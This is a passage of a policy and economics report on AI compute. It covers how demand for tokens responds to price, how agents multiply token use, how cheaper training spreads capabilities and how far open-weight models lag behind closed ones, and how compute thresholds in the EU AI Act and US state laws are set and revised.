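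The estimated elasticity is 0.55 without adjusting for differences between models. Comparing hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08, and also accounting for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity raises it to 1.11. The margin of error on the last figure runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send a request to a cheaper host.

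Switching hosts is one of the easiest changes a customer can make, and it adds nothing to total demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity of total demand is substantially below their estimate, which makes a Jevons paradox unlikely in the short run. They do not rule out a larger response over several years, because companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI.

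Lisk estimated demand for product lines, such as one company's flagship models or its low-cost models, because the price of an individual model changes too rarely to study. Using 27 weeks of data up to February 2026, and assuming that OpenRouter serves half of its potential market, Lisk found an average elasticity of 0.78. If OpenRouter serves two-thirds, the elasticity rises to 1.10.

As with the discount, this is the response when one product line becomes cheaper and its competitors do not. Lisk's equations also imply that if every model on the platform became 1% cheaper, the platform's total use would rise by only about 0.1% (the price coefficient of 0.211 times the one-half share of the market outside OpenRouter). But this figure is close to an assumption, because Lisk's method fixes the size of the outside market relative to OpenRouter and removes any growth that all products share.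 It would therefore miss new customers attracted by lower prices everywhere.

The main estimates therefore differ partly because they answer different questions.

| Evidence | What became cheaper | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp's data, corrected from Tunguz | Average token bought by Ramp's customers | 2.8 |
| Bain | Average token, December 2024 to December 2025 | 2.5 |
| OpenRouter, January–November 2026 | Average token on the platform | 2.1 |
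| Terra discount | One model | 1.8 |
| Luna discount | One model | 1.1 |
| Demirer and colleagues | One host's version of an open model | 1.11 |
| Lisk | One company's models in one tier | 0.78 |

The estimates above 2 include growth that lower prices did not cause. The other estimates are less affected by this problem, but they count customers who only switched as new demand. Both errors make total demand look more elastic than it is, at least over weeks or months. The same marketplace could therefore produce estimates of 0.78 and 2.1 even if the short-run elasticity of total demand were well below 1.

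Price is only one reason for choosing a model, which may be why even the switching estimates are modest. Tunguz (2025) noted that open models' share of OpenRouter use stayed around 22–25% for most of a year, although they cost 10 to 100 times less than proprietary models. Lisk finds that customers switch about 15 times more readily between two open models or two proprietary models than between the two types.

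### How agents multiply tokens

An agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually processes the whole record of the job so far. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A single question then uses 1,000 tokens, but a job of 20 steps uses 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000, or 210,000. A job of 40 steps uses 820,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the tokens.

Most of these tokens are repeats. Providers cache text that the model has already read, meaning they store the results of processing it, and charge up to 90% less when it is reused. In the 20-step job, 190,000 tokens are repeats, so at the full discount the bill is the same as for 39,000 ordinary tokens. Compared with the single question, token use rises 210-fold, cost rises 39-fold and the average price per token falls by 81%. The simple formula would give an elasticity of 3.2, even though no provider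 changed its prices. Data from customers moving from chatbots to agents will contain some of this false elasticity.

Agents already account for a large part of token use. On Vercel's service, just under a quarter of requests end with the model calling an outside tool, such as a search engine or a program. These requests use well over half of all tokens, so on average each uses more than three times as many as other requests. According to a summary by Buteau, a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter also found a move towards long, tool-using jobs.

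The same model can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same work. Dubach reports that on one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 218 million tokens at its maximum effort setting and about a tenth as many at its lowest. A company that moves from the lowest setting to the highest would therefore use about ten times as many tokens for the same tasks.

Most agents still seem to run while people are at work to supervise them. If they ran around the clock, each day would account for about 14% of weekly token use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share in Ramp's data fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The evidence is only suggestive, because an unattended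 agent that answers weekday customer enquiries would produce the same pattern. Still, it counts against the idea that unattended agents have already removed the limit that human working time places on demand for AI.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of compute

Rereading a cached token takes far less computation than processing a new one, so the 210-fold rise in the example overstates the increase in FLOP. Computation per token also depends on the model's size. Ramp reports that in April 2026 its customers paid an average of $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-5-nano and $1.42 for GPT-5.5. Much of that twentyfold difference probably reflects the computation each model needs, but prices are not a reliable guide to FLOP either, since the same customers paid $2.31 for GPT-4o, a much older model.

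Output tokens usually cost three to five times as much as input tokens. Ramp attributes this to the extra computation that output tokens need. Demirer and colleagues give the more precise reason that a model can process a whole prompt in one pass but has to write its answer one token at a time. Reading and writing take a broadly similar number of FLOP per token, but chips spend more of their time waiting for data when a model writes. A shift from reading to writing can therefore raise demand for chips by more than it raises total FLOP.

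A company that doubles its token use but moves to a model that uses a third of the FLOP per token cuts its total FLOP by a third. Converting OpenRouter's 44-fold growth directly into compute could produce a much larger error.

### Is demand still elastic?

OpenRouter's customers used 39% more paid tokens in the four weeks to mid-November than in the four weeks before, but their spending did not grow. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes the flat spending as a sign that the Jevons argument is weakening. The claim that elasticity is falling ever closer to zero goes too far, because the simple formula gives an elasticity of exactly 1 when spending stays level while the price falls.

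But the formula probably overstates how much demand responded to price here too. If token use would have grown by 4.4% a week at constant prices, as it did in Lisk's period, the elasticity over those four weeks was only about 0.5. Many customers also need more than a few weeks to react to a new price, so this estimate covers only the immediate response.

AI spending by Ramp's customers also slowed, growing by 1.5% across August and September, compared with 42% in July, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The average price they paid had fallen by 41% since March, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices and partly because businesses made cheaper models the default for their staff.

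The most worrying figure for AI companies was a 9.7% fall in August in AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms. These firms account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses (Fortune, 2026). But the 9.7% compares Ramp's first estimate for August, $7,205, with a July estimate that Ramp had just raised from about $7,400 to nearly $8,000 because more transactions had come in. August's first estimate was only about 3% below July's first estimate. Ramp also points out that August is a holiday month. In October, total AI spending rose by 1.65% to a new peak, and the top 1% spent more too (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

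Fixed budgets could explain why spending has stayed level. Dubach imagines a bank that has set aside $2 million for AI to review contracts. If the price falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations will struggle to argue that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. Companies have started to set limits. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. OpenRouter's data suggest that large enterprises tend to keep the savings from lower prices, while growing companies built around AI expand their use, according to 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026).

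The case for elastic demand relies on parts of the market that these data miss. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which corporate card data do not capture, and large customers often sign contracts directly. According to Tunguz, Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task in November 2025, and Tunguz infers an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a new model, so some customers may have come for its quality.

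The revenue figures also end before the price cuts of July and August, so they cannot show the response of large customers to those cuts. A shortage of supply may have limited use in the meantime. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying that cloud chips were sold out, and notes that the prices of some flagship models rose during 2026 while those of cheaper models fell. If customers want more tokens at the new price but cannot get them, the data will understate demand.

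On balance, the evidence suggests that the short-run elasticity of total demand is about 1 or somewhat less. It doesn't rule out a much larger response over several years, as companies redesign their work and new kinds of users adopt AI.

Even if spending stayed level, total compute could have risen, depending on why the price fell over those four weeks. If better algorithms caused the whole fall, total FLOP stayed flat while token use rose 39%. If providers simply accepted lower profits, total FLOP also rose 39%.

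### Data that would settle the question

The most useful test would be for a marketplace such as OpenRouter to offer a random selection of customers a discount on every model for six months and compare their total use with that of customers who pay the normal price. Because all models would become cheaper together, switching between them would not affect the result, and random selection would separate the effect of the discount from growth with other causes. The marketplace would also need to record what these customers buy elsewhere, so that it does not count work they merely moved from other providers as new use. The results would not include companies that start using AI only because prices have fallen across the whole market.

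To measure those, researchers would need to follow a broad sample of companies for several years, including ones that do not yet use AI, and record all their spending, whether by card, contract or cloud marketplace. Counting both tokens and tasks completed to a fixed standard would distinguish doing more work from using more tokens on the same work.

AI providers could show how token use translates into compute by publishing how many FLOP they use for inference each quarter, with separate token counts for new input, cached input and output. They could also report how much of each price cut came from better software, cheaper hardware or lower profits. Without those figures, the effect on total compute would remain uncertain even if we knew precisely how demand for tokens responds to price.

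Chip rents give an earlier, rougher signal. Tunguz proposes comparing them with token prices in 2027 and watching whether spending catches up with token volume. If token prices keep falling and rents stay high after new data centres open, demand is probably still elastic. Falling rents would be less conclusive, since new supply can also lower them.

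## How cheaper training changes who trains what

Cheaper training gives a developer a harder decision than cheaper tokens give a customer, who decides how many more to buy. The developer has to pay for a training run before knowing how good the model will be or what it will earn. It can train the same model for less, train a better one for the same money, or raise the budget because it now expects more from a large run. Groups that could not afford to train the old model may now be able to.

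### Performance plotted against investment

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyse these responses with a simple graph in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The horizontal axis shows how much a developer invests in training compute, and the vertical axis shows how well the resulting model performs. Hardware efficiency determines how many FLOP a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those FLOP produce. The curve slopes upwards, and a gain in either kind of efficiency shifts it.

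As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys a better model, which is the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues use the graph to work out who reaches a new ability first. Suppose the ability would cost $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls 4.5-fold a year because algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.5 times the FLOP per dollar. A large company that spends $200 million on each run can afford it in 13 months. A smaller company with $20 million needs 2.6 years, and a university group with $200,000 needs 5.7 years. After those 5.7 years, the large company's $200 million buys a run that would cost $1 trillion with today's chips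 and methods. All three can then train a model with the ability, but the large company still uses ten times as much compute as the smaller one.

This example holds budgets constant, but the largest developers have raised theirs steeply. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the large company raised its budget 3.5-fold a year, in line with the trend for leading models, it would reach the ability in 7 months, and the smaller company's delay would grow from 18 months to two years.

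The example also assumes that everyone has the same methods. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, and companies such as Google design their own chips, so the leaders' real advantage is probably larger than in the example. But the simple graph also leaves out that a small group can use a model someone else has trained, which reduces that advantage.

Developers with smaller budgets can also be the first to reach specialised abilities. The first AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a developer would not need a large budget to be the first to train such a tool.

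### When a developer chooses a larger run

How large a training run a developer chooses depends partly on returns to scale, meaning how much value extra training adds to a model. Effective compute allows a comparison of runs before and after an algorithmic gain. It is the number of FLOP a run would have needed with the old methods to do equally well. After a tenfold efficiency gain, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP.

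A developer maximising profit enlarges a training run until another dollar spent on computation adds only a dollar to the model's value. The table shows how a tenfold efficiency gain changes the FLOP in the most profitable run.

| How value grows with effective compute | Tenfold algorithmic gain | Tenfold hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling raises the value by 15% | 1.8× | 18× |
| Each doubling adds the same number of dollars | 1× | 10× |
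| Each doubling removes 29% of the remaining distance to a ceiling | 0.46× | 4.6× |

Better algorithms increase the FLOP used in a training run only if each doubling keeps raising value by the same percentage. If each doubling adds the same number of dollars instead, the developer trains a much better model with the same FLOP, equivalent to an elasticity of 1. When value is near a ceiling, the developer keeps more than half of the saving. Better chips increase the FLOP in all three cases, though near a ceiling the developer still spends less than half as much on the run.

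Scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and performance, don't show which row applies, because they typically describe how well a model predicts text, while customers pay for useful work. Each doubling of compute improves prediction by less than the last, but a model's value can jump when its performance crosses some level. Chatbots became possible only once larger models could write coherent sentences, which models trained with little compute struggled to do. An automated accountant might be worth little until it almost never makes mistakes. If a saving brings such a level within reach, a developer could replace a small run with a very large one.

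Competition discourages developers from cutting their training budgets when training becomes more efficient. In a simple example, two developers compete for a market worth $4 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute. The most profitable budget for each is $1 billion. If both get the same tenfold algorithmic gain, the best budget is still $1 billion, because a developer that cut its spending would be less likely to win. Both end up with much better models, and total FLOP do not change. Budgets rise only if better models also make the market more valuable.

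If one developer instead keeps the gain secret, the best budget for both falls to about $330 million, because the rival has little hope of winning and the leader can spend less to stay ahead. Real markets rarely follow such a simple rule, but Pilz and colleagues expect small leads to bring outsized rewards in fields such as trading and law.

The new method also has to work at the largest scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI highlights three of DeepSeek's methods. One compresses the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory. The other two involve V3's "experts", which are parts of the network that specialise in different tokens. DeepSeek found a better way to balance work among them and added shared experts that process every token.

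Epoch AI expects these methods to improve performance even in runs larger than any so far, though it based this on the methods' design and did not test them at that scale. If so, a developer with a huge budget could use them to get more from its biggest run, which would make that run a better investment. News of a cheap model therefore need not lead large developers to cut their budgets.

Distillation mainly widens access, because someone has to train the larger model first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek's R1 and models distilled from it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 62.1%, one with 7 billion scored 49.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. None of the distilled models beat R1, so they did not advance the best performance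 available.

Large developers distil their own models too, mostly to serve customers more cheaply. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Distillation by large developers therefore affects total compute mainly through inference, and the effect depends on how much more customers use the cheaper model.

### Reasons to expect smaller runs

Some uses of AI have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and a device that obeys a fixed set of voice commands would work no better if it recognized rarer words. For these uses, a better training method lets a developer build an adequate model with less compute. Smaller developers also catch up, because the leader has little left to improve.

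Good training data may also run out. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that developers could exhaust high-quality text by 2026 if their use of it kept growing. Extra computation achieves less without new data, so a developer short of data has reason not to put all of any saving into more computation. But better methods can also reduce how much data a model needs.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still increasing their use of training data in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that training data per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had used 20 times as much data per parameter as would give the best performance for a training budget under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws.

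A small model trained on a great deal of data takes more compute to train than a larger model of the same quality, but less compute to produce each answer. Training the smaller model can make sense for a developer that expects heavy use. When training gets cheaper, the developer can therefore put the savings into more training compute to reduce the compute needed for inference.

A smaller final run also need not mean a smaller budget, because a developer can spend the saving on more experiments.

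Total training compute depends on the number of runs and their size, just as total coal use in Jevons's analysis depended on the number of furnaces and the coal each one burned. If a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train now takes 10²⁵, ten developers can each train one with the same total compute that a single developer used before, and an eleventh would raise the total. But a group has much less reason to train its own model if it can download one that is equally good.

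### How soon a smaller budget is enough

A training requirement falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln r years, where r is the yearly algorithmic gain. The first and last rows of the table use the ends of Barnett's range of published estimates, 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The last column also assumes that a dollar buys 1.49 times as many FLOP each year, the recent trend for chip purchases.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP | Cost falls to a tenth |
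|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 8.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 4 years | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 2.2 years | 6 months |

Legal thresholds are set in FLOP, but the number of groups that can train a model depends on its cost in dollars, which falls faster than the FLOP required. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30% of its top speed, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $185 million and 10²⁵ cost about $19 million. One H100 running at that speed performs about 10²² FLOP in a year.

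The table's 60-fold annual rate is probably too fast to use for planning. MIRI's data give gains of 16- to 26-fold a year at three capability levels that exclude inefficient starting models such as Grok. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in eight and a half to ten months.

The times for reaching 10²² FLOP are much more speculative, since they require a 10,000-fold efficiency gain for the same ability. A model small enough to train on one chip might be unable to have that ability. Epoch AI's Anson Ho would be surprised if distillation could make a model a hundred times smaller without losing some of its broad capabilities.

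Even the nearer times are based only on the cost of one successful run. A new developer that doesn't already know the right method must also pay for experiments first. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that follow the leaders closely, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A group with only $19 million would therefore probably fail to train the $19 million model.

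### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer a rough check on these times because they show when an ability becomes available outside the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

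The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier models show no clear trend in their lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla champions open software, but its figure is slightly less favourable to open models than Epoch AI's.

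The choice of test has a larger effect on the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months where the questions are public and 8–10 months where they are private. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter lag probably understates how far behind open models are. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

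In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

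Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that by October the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood 6–7 months before. Barry used a different index from AISI's tests, so this result does not necessarily mean the lag had grown since then. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Epoch AI also got working attacks on the Firefox browser from GLM-5.3.

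A model can be close behind the leading models in general ability but much further behind in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a government assessment of cyber ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. The exercises in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included turning a known software flaw into a working attack. An official who wants to use the lag to prepare defences therefore needs to know the lag for the particular ability, which could be much longer or shorter than the general one.

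### Why the lag is not a measure of training efficiency

Many open-weight developers have far less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where many of the strongest open models come from. Better methods alone could have closed a tenfold gap in 93 days only if they were improving more than 8,000-fold a year, and no estimate supports that rate.

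Followers also enlarge their training runs. Suppose an open-weight developer trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, and both increase their training compute fivefold and improve their methods threefold each year. The follower's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so it matches the leader's current model after ln 10 ÷ ln 15 years, or about 10 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, matching it takes about 7 months. Both times are longer than most of the measured lags in general ability.

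Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, could account for the difference. Ho tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. A threefold reduction would cut the two calculated lags to about 5 and 4 months, close to what Epoch AI and Mozilla measured. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. But the match with the measured lags does not prove that distillation is the explanation, because a smaller gap in training compute would fit them equally well.

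Followers can also copy ideas without using a leader's model. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, knowing only the outline of its design and using roughly half the compute. The team's model scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower many failed experiments, though leaders can copy ideas that followers publish.

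Closed developers have advantages that cheaper training does not remove. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, which is hard to collect when customers run the model on their own machines. A closed developer can also withhold its best model, which makes that model harder for others to distil. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which may be one reason the lag is longer in cybersecurity. The measured lag can also understate the leaders' technical lead, because they may have reached the same scores in private before releasing a model.

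The lag depends mostly on who decides to publish weights. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 pays nothing for its training. Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on each of its Firefox attacks, far less than training such a model would cost. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

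Most people therefore get access to an ability long before they could afford to train a model that has it. But this depends on companies with large budgets continuing to give their models away, and those companies change their minds. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later backed away from releasing its best ones, while Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the strongest closed. If the leading open-weight developers all kept their strongest models closed, the measured lag would grow even if training costs kept falling at the same rate.

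## Setting a compute threshold and revising it

More efficient training makes compute thresholds hard to set, because the number in a statute stays the same while training changes. Developers train bigger models each year, so more models exceed the threshold, while better methods let some equally capable models stay below it.

### The thresholds now in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, guard the model against intruders, and test it, including by attacking it. This summary follows the wording in force since 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

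Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. The provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

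Officials use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

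The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

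New York's lawmakers also started from a compute threshold of 10²⁶. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that their bill added a dollar threshold, which an early version of California's lacked. The resulting RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

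The laws also differ in when they apply. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that a model still in internal testing may fall outside the EU's duties because they depend on a company placing the model on the market. In Illinois, developing a model can trigger the law. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but its report is due only when it releases the model.

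### Why training compute comes first

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as the best available first filter. Models trained with more compute generally have more abilities, including ones people could misuse. More capable models also attract more users, so a failure does more damage. Large training runs are expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small firms.

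Another advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it begins, because they have to reserve the chips. Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's recitals, providers are expected to know this in advance for the same reason. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. The rule is also hard to evade at any given moment, since a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

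But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Some large models are harmless, while a small specialised model may be harmful. The first AlphaFold took only a hundred-thousandth of the compute set as the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold to decide which models officials examine, and tests of those models to decide which safeguards to require. A developer might have to take precautions before testing is finished, but should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

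Their advice to count only pre-training has held up less well. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. They wrote before reasoning models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning, efficiency and distillation among the things that undermine the EU threshold. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital of the AI Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

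Even a complete count of compute can miss large improvements in a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses another 1% of that compute on improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. The total is still under 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵.

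Distillation has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens from a competitor's chatbot, as MiniMax may have done with Claude. If a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, generating all that text takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, a five-hundredth of the EU threshold. Counting this adds little to the developer's total. The computation used to train the competitor's model would add enough to matter, but neither California's definition nor the recital mentions it.

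### Reasons to raise the line and reasons to lower it

Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold over time, but they also give reasons to raise it. Officials may learn that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers will cross the threshold, and the duties are harder for them to bear. Society's defences may also improve, and a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once most of the flaws are fixed.

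Which reason should prevail depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act targets models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. As the most advanced models improve, a model has to be more capable to qualify, so the threshold should rise. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", such as after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency, but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

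California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone do this remains dangerous after better models appear, so by that reasoning the compute threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. But the legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that their models might eventually need another law.

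These aims soon require very different thresholds. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has to rise to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in three years to keep pace with them. To keep covering models as capable as those that 10²⁵ FLOP could train at the start, it has to fall over the same period to about 3.7 × 10²³ if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or to 10²² if they become ten times as efficient. The last figure is below the threshold that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

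Whether a training run crosses the threshold also depends on how the developer responds to an efficiency gain. Suppose a developer has planned a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model near its performance ceiling, as in the previous section's example. After a tenfold algorithmic gain, it would choose 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and drop below the EU threshold with a much better model. If the tenfold gain came from cheaper chips instead, it would choose 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay well above the threshold. An official who knows only that training has become ten times cheaper can't tell whether the developer will drop below the threshold.

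### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from hardware investment, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. Epoch AI then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. It draws the expected number of models from that distribution and counts those above a given threshold.

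In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the hardware for it costs $200 billion by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI lowered its initial investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios because they implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute where Heim and Koessler also worked. It gives 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2028.

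| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median scenario | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 (10 and 80 in the other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 (61 and 528 in the other scenarios) |
| GovAI | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103–306 |
| GovAI | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45–148 |

The two forecasts are compatible. If Epoch AI's median count grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, towards the top of GovAI's range. In that scenario, the number of notable models released per year grows by only 18% annually, so most of the increase comes from models accumulating and from training runs growing past a fixed threshold.

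Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Only two of the estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. They are 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4. The list has no models released after mid-2025 and omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere puts at about 5 × 10²⁶, so it can't show whether the forecast of 30 by January 2027 is on course. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months.

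Many of the 33 models could be on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 25 models with a figure are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold, although some of those figures come from better data. The Commission must by law publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should be more reliable because providers have to notify the Commission.

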